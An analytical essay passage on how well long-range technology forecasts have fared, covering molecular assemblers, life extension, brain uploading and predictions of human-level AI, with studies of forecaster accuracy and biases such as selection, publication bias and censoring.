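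Reprogramming also can't repair mutations in DNA, though it can change the marks on it. Fike (2026) reports in *Scientists May Have Found the Ultimate Limit of the Human Lifespan* that these mutations may limit lifespan even if doctors fix all reversible damage.

### The missing assembler

In 1995 *Wired* asked five researchers when someone would build a molecular assembler of the kind Drexler had proposed. Drexler said 2015, and the other answers ranged from 2000 to 2025. Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize the next year and later became Drexler's best-known critic, gave the earliest date. All five dates have passed, as have Krieger's forecast of 20 to 25 years and Yudkowsky's forecast of 2010, and nobody has built an assembler.

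Scientists can move single atoms, though. In 1989 Don Eigler of IBM used a microscope's needle to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials, and in 2003 a team in Osaka pulled single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back by mechanical force alone. Physicists now place phosphorus atoms in silicon to make experimental quantum computers. These methods are precise but extremely slow. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms, so a machine placing one atom a second would need more than a thousand trillion years to assemble it. Drexler's plan therefore depends on enormous numbers of machines working at once, which would require machines that can build more machines.

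In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, Smalley argued that this would never work. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, a machine would have to control every atom near the reaction site, and there isn't room for that many "fingers". The fingers would also be made of atoms, and the atom they were carrying would often stick to them.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed separate fingers for each atom. His machines would hold a reactive molecule at the end of an arm and press it against the right spot. He pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells by following genetic instructions, as proof that molecular machines can assemble complicated products. In a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water, which limits what they can make. Drexler said his machines would work without water and use different chemistry.

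The Osaka experiment shows that Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem is not a universal obstacle. But his answer about water was good, because the ribosome proves only that machines of its own kind are possible, and nobody had an example of the dry, rigid machines that Drexler had designed.

Richard Jones, a physicist who wrote *Soft Machines* (2004), concentrated on how hard those machines would be to build. At the nanoscale, surfaces stick together and heat constantly shakes everything. Living cells exploit these conditions by using floppy molecules that fold themselves up and find their partners by bumping into them. Jones thought Drexler had applied the engineering of large machines at a scale where it works badly. The surfaces of small diamond parts might rearrange themselves, and friction could waste a great deal of energy.

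Drexler had already calculated the effects of heat and friction in *Nanosystems*, and he proposed to avoid many of the other problems by running the machines in a sealed vacuum. Jones then asked how the factory would let in raw materials without letting in water and other stray molecules. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the dispute in 2006. It concluded that nobody could yet predict how fast or accurate such machines would be, or the best way to develop them, and it recommended experiments.

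The most successful work since then has drawn on biology. Chemists fold DNA into chosen shapes and have built small molecules that join a few amino acids in a set order. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins. In 1981, Drexler had proposed engineered proteins as a first step, and he was right that they were a promising place to start. There is still no schedule for the later steps, from proteins to rigid machines and then to a desktop factory.

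### Frozen patients and copied minds

Most cryonicists avoid giving a date for revival. In *Letters to the Editor* (Drexler and Donaldson, 1998), Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician and cryonicist, warned against assuming that nanotechnology would repair the damage. He argued that working out the original state of a badly frozen brain is a different problem from scanning a healthy one, and that nobody can know that it's possible without knowing how the brain stores memories and what freezing destroyed. "For all we know", he wrote, a badly frozen patient "might have been totally destroyed".

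Preservation has improved since then. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota stored rat kidneys at very low temperatures for up to 100 days, then warmed them and transplanted them into rats, and the kidneys kept the rats alive. Nobody has stored and revived a whole mammal this way.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a "conservative projection" for uploading. Scientists mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny worm in 1986 and the roughly 139,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, an average of one doubling every 4.3 years. At that rate, a complete map of the human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, would arrive in about 2107. AI has made it much faster to trace neurons in images, so the real date could be far earlier. But a map still doesn't show everything a simulation would need, such as the strength of each connection.

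### Why these fields are slower than computing

A study of mouse lifespan takes about three years, whereas an engineer can test a new chip design on a computer in hours. A laboratory that started in 2004 could have finished only seven such mouse studies in sequence by now. According to an article in *Generations*, the journal of the American Society on Aging, it would take at least 50 years to prove that a therapy extends human life by half.

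A large effect on ageing would show up in death rates long before anyone reached 120. Suppose 10 percent of the untreated people in a trial would die within five years. A drug that made people one year younger would cut this to about 9 percent, and researchers would need about 27,000 volunteers for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A drug that made people ten years younger would cut it to about 4 percent, and 550 volunteers would be enough. Trials could therefore show fairly quickly if de Grey's therapies work as well as he hopes, but the small yearly gains that medicine usually makes are much harder to confirm.

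Safety rules also delay new technologies. Darwin recalls in *Cryonics and Technological Inevitability* that surgeons in the 1950s built a heart-lung machine from beer-industry tubing, tried it on dogs and started using it on patients almost immediately. He thinks it inconceivable that anyone could do this today. He also sees good reasons for caution with some technologies, including nanotechnology, which he considers more dangerous than nuclear power.

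Medicine and nanotechnology also lack a measure like computing power per dollar. The cost of reading a genome has fallen even faster than the cost of computing, but this has not made drugs cheap. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. A forecaster who had extrapolated that trend instead of the price of computers would have expected medicine to slow down. Assemblers have no trend to extrapolate, because nobody has built one.

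AI has shortened some of these steps. It can predict a protein's shape in minutes, a job that used to take months or years in the laboratory, and it can suggest new drugs. Insilico took about 18 months to choose rentosertib. People first received it in 2021, and five years later it is in the last phase of trials before approval. If discovering a drug takes four years and testing takes eight, making discovery ten times faster only shortens the whole process from 12 years to 8.4.

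Kurzweil answers that AI will replace most trials, with "biological simulators" producing in hours the data that now takes years. But before researchers could trust a simulator, they would have to check its predictions about ageing against real people as they aged, which would take years.

Steele quotes a similar prediction from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. This could happen if AI finds treatments with effects large enough to show up in small trials, or if it greatly raises the share of drugs that succeed in trials. Neither has happened on a large scale yet, and Kurzweil's date for escape velocity is only six years away.

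## Whether other long-range forecasters do better

Transhumanists' missed dates for assemblers and anti-ageing treatments are little evidence of a flaw particular to them if everyone who forecasts decades ahead misses by as much. A few people have graded long-range forecasters outside the movement, and their results allow a rough comparison.

### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The book drew on five years of work at Kahn's think tank, the Hudson Institute. Luke Muehlhauser (2017), a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy who had earlier run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list in 2002. They used a five-point scale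 from "bingo" to "what were they thinking?" About 45 percent of the items earned an average grade of "okay" or better, meaning a good prediction that had come true.

The experts gave their highest marks to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave their lowest marks to forecasts of mining with nuclear explosives, cheap missile defence and human hibernation, an idea similar to cryonics.

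Every item had the same deadline, so an invention that arrived in 1970 counted the same as one that arrived in 1999. The list can therefore show that forecasts were too early, but not that they were too late. It is better evidence about confidence than about timing. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. They also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour imply a probability of 83 percent, so Muehlhauser reasons that they must have given the first hundred items a higher probability than that. On this reading, they expected at least 83 successes and got about 45.

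Kahn and Wiener wrote "give or take a factor of five," so they probably weren't drawing exact boundaries. But even if they meant only 65 percent, they were overconfident by 20 points. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, accepts that past forecasters were overconfident. But he notes that people often get 40 to 50 percent of their interesting predictions right, and he thinks that is good enough for such forecasts to deserve attention. He was one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives at the time and was arguing that people should take forecasts about AI seriously. Kahn and Wiener's list was overconfident, but it would still have been useful to a reader who halved their confidence.

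### 435 forecasts from official reports

Open Philanthropy also paid a consultancy, Bryce Space and Technology, to check forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. For the resulting report, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins and her team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, mostly by governments and international bodies, and determined the outcomes of 435.

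A forecast succeeded if it missed the event's actual date by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003, and an event that came too early counted as a failure. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35 percent. *The Year 2000* scored about the same, with 12 successes among the 32 forecasts that the team could check.

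| Group of forecasts | Checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Population and society | 135 | 41% |
| The economy | 91 | 19% |
| Ten years ahead | 47 | 34% |
| More than 20 years ahead | 260 | 36% |
| Made by extending measured trends | 80 | 48% |
| Made by asking experts | 61 | 16% |

The last two rows may support Kurzweil and Moravec, who extended measured trends, less than they seem to. Trend forecasts in this study usually predict the measured quantity itself, such as the size of a city, whereas Kurzweil used the price of computing to predict the arrival of human-level AI. And the poor score for experts comes from a single document, a 1964 RAND Corporation study.

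Mullins concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, which she estimates would succeed 21 percent of the time. Her test doesn't support that conclusion, because it could only show whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, and in the data she used for it the experts scored 17 percent. The 21 percent is also arbitrary, because it assumes that each event was equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year window. Doubling the window would roughly halve the figure. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, wasn't convinced by this baseline either. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that we can learn little from old forecasts, because most are vague, few include probabilities, and nobody recorded what ordinary people expected at the time.

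In the study, long-range forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. If that were true in general, a movement whose forecasts leaned early would be unusual. But the team could calculate timing errors only for the 236 of 423 forecasts whose events had happened. On average, those events came about a year before the predicted date. That average excludes the other 187 forecasts, including some of the most premature.

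After the team removed outliers, 58 of the RAND experts' forecasts remained. Nineteen had come true and 39 had not. The 19 came true an average of six years sooner than predicted, which makes the experts look too cautious, but that average leaves out the other 39.

### Novelists, futurists and a programmer

Karnofsky wanted to test people who thought seriously about future technology but hadn't become famous for being right. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked a small company, Arb Research, to grade predictions from their non-fiction.

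Dan Luu, who rated Kurzweil's predictions 7 percent accurate, began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Several had made predictions that were too few or too vague to grade. For contrast, he added people he remembered as accurate, and he admits that choosing them from memory could bias the result.

| Forecaster | Looking ahead | Graded by | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 30 years or more | Arb | 44% |
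| Clarke | 30 years or more | Arb | 47% |
| Heinlein | 30 years or more | Arb | 32% |
| Patrick Dixon, business futurist | Up to about 25 years | Luu | 10% |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Up to about 25 years | Luu | 3% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Mostly 5 to 10 years | Luu | 50% |

Part of the gap between the novelists and the futurists comes from how they were graded. Arb left out ambiguous cases and near misses. Asimov had 14 of these, and counting them as wrong would lower his score to 35 percent. Luu graded predictions as written, with occasional half credit. He says that also giving credit for the right general direction, as people often do with futurists, would raise Yegge's score from 50 percent to between 78 and 89 percent. Luu thinks the record of futurists is bad, while Karnofsky calls it fine, but they applied different standards.

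The difficulty of the predictions also matters. Asimov got 10 of his 21 hardest predictions right, including one from 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Heinlein got 1 of his 17 hardest right, and the easier ones he got right included a prediction that nobody would invent time travel.

Kurzweil's 7 percent is between Kaku's score and Dixon's, so his accuracy is ordinary for a futurist under Luu's scoring rules. In 1981, the space-colony designer Gerard O'Neill predicted many space colonies by about 2010. Luu found that all of O'Neill's predictions that had come due were wrong.

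Luu attributes the better records to detailed knowledge. Yegge predicted mostly modest changes in his own industry. The economist Bryan Caplan has, by his own count, won all 23 of his public bets, but he does it by waiting for other people to make rash claims and betting against them. Someone who had bet this way against the Extropians would have won every bet whose date has passed. The same method would give no warning of a big change until it was almost certain.

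### The founders of AI

The closest comparison for predictions of human-level AI is with the researchers who started the field. Herbert Simon, one of them, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers often date the prediction to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser (2016) dates it to 1960.

Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this prediction, because Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in work such as driving earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers. This only partly defends Simon, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller there than in other jobs. He was explaining why people would still have work in 1980, and his claim about what machines could do was decades too early. In 1957 he had also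 predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, kept revising his date. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between 1972 and 1989. He said 1978 in 1962, and by 1970 he said about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date became about 15 years later between 1959 and 1970.

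Many of their colleagues were nearly as hopeful. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32 percent expected them in 20 to 50 years. More than half of the respondents gave dates that had passed by 2022.

Other evidence of early hype is less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky said the reporter had made up the quote. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong and described a robot as nearly ready to explore the moon alone when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

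Some forecasters were sceptical from the start. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, writing in 1960, expected a period in which people and computers would think together before machines could think alone. He suggested that this period would last 15 years but added that it might be "10 or 500", a range that probably contains the right answer but is too wide to be much use for planning.

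Muehlhauser also asked whether experts had repeatedly oversold AI, as critics of today's forecasts often say. He found one major wave of optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. Most researchers then became cautious, and the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow tasks. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" during that boom to warn one another against promising too much.

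A collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI contains only three made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. Eighteen came from futurists active on the Extropian and related mailing lists from the 1990s onward, and another 23 from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The AI founders' forecasts had been as early as the Extropians', but most of the founders' successors stopped giving dates, while transhumanists began giving them. The pattern may be partly an illusion, because contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assembled the collection and may have missed forecasts published outside its circles.

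### Right about what, wrong about when

In a short post, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser wrote that educated opinion at any given time "massively underestimates" what technology will be able to do. In his view, futurists judge this far better, as long as they respect known physics, but they are often too optimistic about dates and are as bad as everyone else at predicting social effects and which products will sell.

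He presented this as an impression from tracking down many old predictions, and said a systematic survey would be nice but expensive. One commenter, drawing on Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits*, agreed that forecasts are more often too optimistic than too conservative, but thought most are wrong no matter who makes them.

The history of AI fits Muehlhauser's description well. Good and Turing took thinking machines seriously when few educated people did, and Good's dates were much too early. But Muehlhauser's comparison favours the futurists. Building a technology proves that it was possible, but almost nothing can prove that it is impossible, because its defenders can always reply that nobody has built it yet. Nobody has built Drexler's assembler, for example, and his supporters can still say he was right that it is feasible.

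To decide how to count technologies that nobody had yet shown to be possible or impossible, Muehlhauser looked at whether educated opinion was moving towards the futurists, as it was on human-level AI. Such a shift is reasonable evidence when it follows experiments, but weaker evidence when people change their minds because the futurists have become more famous.

### When forecasters give odds

LessWrong has surveyed its readers since 2009, and their predictions for the singularity were surprisingly cautious. The median year was 2067 in the 2009 survey and 2080 in the 2011 survey. A quarter of the 2011 answers were 2050 or earlier, and a quarter were 2150 or later. This spread shows how much readers disagreed, not how unsure any one reader was.

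The readers did show some skill with probabilities. In *2014 Survey Results*, which counted 1,503 respondents, they also gave probabilities for claims with known answers. For every ten percentage points they added to a probability, claims were on average 9.1 points more likely to be true. This is close to the ideal of ten, but people who know how well they remember facts may still be badly calibrated about events decades away.

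Hanson's idea futures also became a working market. According to Midas Oracle's *HISTORY* (2007), he was the godfather of the Foresight Exchange, a play-money market that opened in 1994.

Market prices are hard to read as probabilities when a claim won't be settled for decades. Suppose a claim about 2045 trades at 20 cents on the dollar, and a trader in 2025 is certain it is false. Betting against it costs 80 cents and pays a dollar 20 years later, a return of about 1.1 percent a year. Few people would tie up money for that, so the price can stay at 20 cents even if most traders think the chance is close to zero.

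Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, found a way to detect overconfidence before the outcome is known. In late 2024 he asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many of them, he asked readers to give a range they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them (Carlini 2025). If the group had been well calibrated, about 90 percent of such ranges would contain the answer on average.

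He found the same overconfidence throughout the survey, both in people who expected AI to take everyone's job and in people who thought it a passing fad. Some of the sceptics were probably already wrong when they answered, because they gave AI no chance of beating half the contestants in a programming contest, which a model could already do. So overconfidence about AI is not limited to people who expect it soon, and the superforecasters of 2022, who gave such late dates, may prove to have been overconfident too.

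### Comparing like with like

Kahn and Wiener are the closest comparison to Kurzweil, because they too published a long list of technologies for a fixed year and were sure of most of them. Their score of 45 percent is close to the 42 percent that Armstrong's volunteers gave Kurzweil for 2009, although they were predicting 33 years ahead and he only ten. His score for 2019 fell to 24 percent. Part of the difference is that Kurzweil often predicted that people would commonly use a technology, while many of Kahn and Wiener's items only name an invention.

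The forecasts in the official reports that Bryce checked reach about as far ahead as the transhumanists' did, but many are on easier subjects. Someone in 1980 forecasting the population in 2000 could start from the people already alive. Yegge's predictions are too short-range to compare fairly with Vinge's, and Caplan's bets are too cautious to compare with the predictions of anyone who expects radical change.

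Simon and the young Yudkowsky made similarly bold predictions, since both expected machines to match people within about twenty years. But Yudkowsky's mistake is harder to excuse because he had forty more years of evidence, including the failure of Simon's prediction.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that people who predict human-level AI in public statements give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. Some of the surveys also drew on groups that were probably more optimistic than most, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*. Attendees of a 2009 conference on human-level AI gave a median date of 2040, and those at a 2011 Oxford meeting on its impacts gave 2050. In 2011, Legg publicly gave a date of 2028. Comparing his date or Kurzweil's with the median of an anonymous survey therefore partly compares people who publish their forecasts with people who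 don't.

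## Whether the errors have a structural cause

People who publish a date for human-level AI may differ from survey respondents in what they hope for, what they know, or why they make predictions. If one of these differences shifts their dates in a known direction, readers can correct for it without waiting to see when human-level AI arrives. Critics have usually looked first at the forecasters' hopes, and especially at how those hopes might relate to their ages.

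### Dates within a lifetime

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had compared the dates people publicly predicted for mind uploading with the years they would turn 70. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote that the two matched for every person. Maes never wrote up the talk or kept the data, so nobody can check how many people she found or how close the matches were.

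Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, turned her observation into a law in 2007. He named it after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed people placing other hoped-for technologies within their own lifetimes. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium, defines the point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. The law holds that most favourable predictions about technology fall before that point. Kelly charted all the predictions of the singularity he could find. Half of them fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100.

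Even with that generous lifespan, only half of the predictions fit the law, which says that most should. Predictions can also fit it by accident. A 35-year-old who expects to live to 80 can name any of the next 45 years, so a young movement's predictions will tend to fit the law even if nobody is thinking about death.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested a stricter version, closer to what Maes reported, in which people expect the technology at the very end of their lives. They used 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, a collection that AI Impacts later cut to 65. For 55 of the predictions, they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of those 55 dates (22 percent) fell within five years of the forecaster's estimated death.

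Kaj Sotala posted the individual figures from an earlier count in a discussion of Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012). He assumed a lifespan of 80 years for most people and kept one prediction per person, which left 37 predictions. Nine of the predicted dates fell in the ten years up to the forecaster's expected death, five in the ten years after it, and three between 11 and 20 years before it. There is a small cluster where Maes would have expected one, but with so few people it could easily be chance.

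AI Impacts used a simpler test that doesn't require guessing when anyone will die. If everyone expected AI on their 80th birthday, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be −1. In the cleaned collection the correlation was −0.017, so older forecasters predicted about the same waits as younger ones.

That result suggests why the law looked so convincing. I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge were both 48 when they made their best-known forecasts, and the latest dates they gave fell when they would be 83 and 85. When a middle-aged person predicts something in "about thirty years", the date falls near the end of a normal lifespan, whatever the reason for the prediction. Yudkowsky, by contrast, was 22 in October 2001 and expected the singularity by the time he was about 40. If Maes's sample consisted mostly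 of people in their forties, she could have found a striking match between their predictions and their lifespans even if fear of death played no part.

A narrower version of the law could still be true. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that uploading or a singularity might save a person from dying, whereas human-level AI wouldn't do so directly, so the motive should be stronger in the cases Maes studied. The 2011 *LessWrong* survey is some evidence against this for the singularity. Half the respondents were 25 or younger, and the median predicted date was 2080, when a 25-year-old would be 94, though some may have been counting on better medicine to live that long. For uploading, Maes's lost sample is still the main evidence.

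AI Impacts also proposed testing for wishful thinking more broadly by checking whether people who expect AI to turn out well also expect it sooner. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had already collected suitable data in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and what their long-run effect on humanity would be.

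| Group | Median date for a 50% chance | Chance of a good outcome | Chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two Oxford conferences on human-level AI | 2040 | 53% | 36% |
| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 2050 | 60% | 21% |

The Oxford group expected such machines ten years sooner than the most-cited researchers did, but was more worried about them, giving a 24 percent chance of an existential catastrophe against the researchers' 8 percent. The pattern may differ among individuals, but if hope alone explained the earlier dates, the Oxford group would have been less worried than the researchers.

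### Always about twenty years away

According to an older joke, human-level AI is always about twenty years away, whatever the forecaster's age. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this, since 34 of the 95 predictions they examined put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong describes the usual explanation, which is that a date twenty or thirty years away is close enough to make the subject seem urgent, but far enough away that the forecaster will have retired before anyone can check.

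But a cluster of predictions at 20 years doesn't show that people were repeating a formula, since they might have had reasons to think AI was 20 years away. The joke is accurate only if the predicted distance stays the same as the decades pass, and the evidence for that is mixed.

In public statements, the wait between a prediction and the date it gives does seem to have stayed roughly the same. AI Impacts found similar waits in predictions made before and after 2000, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the length of its wait. The exceptions were six predictions made before 1980, whose waits were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance only about one time in 64. But most of the predictions came from a single period of about twenty years, so a gradual change would have been hard to detect.

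Survey estimates of how far away human-level AI is have changed a great deal. According to AI Impacts, the median respondent in 1972 thought it was 50 years away. The 2016 survey of AI researchers put it 45 years away, and *2022 AI expert survey results* gives a preliminary figure of 37. A year later, Grace and colleagues found a wait of 24 years. The expected wait fell by 21 years between 2016 and 2023, though only seven years had passed. These researchers responded to new evidence, but late and all at once.

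Armstrong and Sotala also found that the predicted waits in the 15 predictions that had already failed were distributed much like those in the rest of their collection. They suspected that recent forecasters were making the same mistakes as their predecessors. The similarity is a good reason to doubt the forecasters' method, since a forecaster in 2010 knew far more than one in 1965 and should have made a different prediction. But it gives little reason to think the recent dates are too early, because if people in every decade predict a wait of twenty years, the people in one decade will be right.

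### The expert who wasn't in the spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and non-experts gave almost identical predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and concluded that expertise added nothing to such forecasts. Among 62 experts, 34 percent chose a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39 percent of 33 non-experts.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread their own spreadsheet, and both agreed with her. The spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert, only one for how each person had reached the prediction. In that column, 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", which seems to have meant an expert's unexplained intuition or a layperson's reliance on experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted an AI researcher could count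 as an expert. Brooks, Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber were each counted as experts for some predictions and non-experts for others.

Armstrong then redid the comparison by occupation. "AGI researchers" here means people who worked directly on human-level AI, which was a small and unfashionable speciality in those years.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
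|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they no longer look alike. AGI researchers and futurists, the two groups with the closest links to transhumanism, were the most likely to put AI about twenty years away. The mistake doesn't affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law, which compared predicted dates with the predictors' lifespans and didn't use the column.

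### Who joins

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median dates for predictions made since 2000: 2031 for futurists, 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, and 2101 for everyone else. The futurist and "everyone else" groups had only six people each. The difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is better supported because it is based on 29 people. About 85 percent of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher.

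Such a gap can appear even if everyone reasons without bias. Suppose human-level AI is 50 years away, and a large population makes guesses that average 50 years, with a standard deviation of 20. Only people who expect it within 40 years find it urgent enough to join a movement about it. If the guesses follow a normal curve, the cut-off is half a standard deviation below the average, and the members' average guess is

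50 − 20 × *φ*(−0.5) ÷ *Φ*(−0.5) = 50 − 20 × 0.352 ÷ 0.309 ≈ 27 years

where *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off and *Φ* is the share of people below it. About 31 percent of the population joins. The members expect AI 23 years too soon, although nobody indulged in wishful thinking and nobody changed their mind after joining.

The members' guesses also vary less, with a standard deviation of about 10 years instead of 20. A new member will find that most of the others roughly agree with them, and will become more confident if they treat this as independent confirmation. Selection can therefore lead to both of the faults that critics allege, early predictions and overconfidence.

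AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that selection bias could be as large as the gaps between the groups' predictions, or roughly two decades for AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers. It attributes most of the error to the smaller group, because the larger group's average hardly changes when a few optimists leave it.

That reasoning works only if the whole population is right on average. Suppose the guesses in the example stayed the same but human-level AI arrived in 30 years instead of 50. The members' guess of 27 years would then be three years too early, and the non-members' guess of 60 would be 30 years too late. The gap between the groups is 33 years in both cases, so you can't tell from it which group is closer to the truth.

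### Or who knows more

A rival explanation is that AGI researchers were close enough to the work to see something others had missed. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered this alongside selection and the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. She hoped to distinguish the explanations by the shapes of the groups' predictions. Under the planning fallacy, AGI researchers might shorten every predicted wait by the same fraction, such as half. Selection would make their predictions look like the earliest part of the AI researchers' range. Better knowledge would make their predictions cluster more tightly, or avoid dates that insiders knew to be wrong. She found that all these patterns fitted the data about equally well.

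People with inside knowledge have predicted AI progress relatively well, at least over short periods. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* accepts that the leaders of AI companies are an optimistic group with a reason to exaggerate, since they need to raise money. But it also says that they see the next generation of systems before anyone else, and that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic.

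Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. How optimistic each person is about technology in general could easily account for part of the difference.

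The explanation from knowledge also fits some people much better than others. A company leader in 2024 could see the results of an unreleased model. The Extropians of the 1990s mostly read the same books and articles as everyone else. Joining their mailing list required only an interest in the future, so selection is a more plausible explanation for them. The planning fallacy fits Yudkowsky especially well, because he moved his predicted date earlier when he thought he had worked out how to build the machine himself.

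### What gets into print

Even within one group, some opinions are more likely to reach the public than others. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates are more likely to be publicised. People who expect human-level AI in ten years have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in a hundred, and publishers prefer alarming books to reassuring ones. People also tend to state views they think are unusual, which favours very late dates as well as very early ones.

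The subject a writer chooses can also bias a collection of predictions toward early dates. If ten people each wrote a book about life in 2050, and each expected human-level AI in a different decade of this century, their dates would run from about 2005 to 2095 and average 2050. The five who expected it before 2050 would include it in their books. The other five would describe a world without it and probably give no date. Someone who collected dates from all ten books would find five, with an average of 2025.

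People who collect predictions can make this worse. The original version of Armstrong and Sotala's collection counted Kurzweil's bet with Kapor as a prediction by Kurzweil but recorded nothing for Kapor, who had committed himself just as publicly to the opposite view.

People who think human-level AI is impossible give no date for it, so collections of predicted dates leave them out. Müller and Bostrom report that organisers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held to mark fifty years of AI research, asked the audience when machines would at the earliest be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 said it would take more than 50 years and another 50 said never. Armstrong noticed that his collection contained no prediction from before the 1990s with a wait of more than fifty years, because sceptics in that period usually said that AI couldn't be done at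 all.

AI Impacts estimated the size of these effects by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. The AI researchers whom Alexander Kruel interviewed gave a median date of 2062, compared with 2051 in AI researchers' public statements. AGI researchers gave a slightly earlier date in the interviews (2031) than in public statements (2033). AI Impacts put the overall effect at less than ten years, which is too small to explain the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers.

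Some pressures also discourage people from publishing early dates. Shane Legg's colleagues kept human-level AI out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks, so their dates are missing from any collection of published forecasts. This reluctance may persist. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about when computers might become capable of subjective experience, asked participants to guess one another's answers. On average, specialists in AI research and policy guessed that their group's median probability for such minds by 2040 would be 32 percent, but it was 50 percent. People with short timelines may keep quiet about them in professional company, or the survey may have attracted more of these people than the participants realised.

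### Why every miss so far is early

Until human-level AI exists, a list of misses can contain only early dates, whoever made the forecasts. Statisticians call this kind of distortion censoring.

Suppose human-level AI will arrive in 2035, and 100 forecasters have given dates that average 2035, with a standard deviation of 15 years, so the group has no bias. The start of 2026 is 0.6 standard deviations before their average, so about 27 of the dates will have passed by then. Those 27 are early by an average of 18 years, and a critic who collected them would have what looks like strong evidence that forecasters predict too early. The other 73 dates are late by an average of about seven years, which balances the early ones, but nobody can know that in 2026.

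Now suppose human-level AI arrives in 2060. The same 27 dates have passed by 2026, so the critic has the same list, but this time the critic is right because the group as a whole is 25 years too early. The two situations look identical until human-level AI arrives or fails to, so the misses alone can't show which one we are in.

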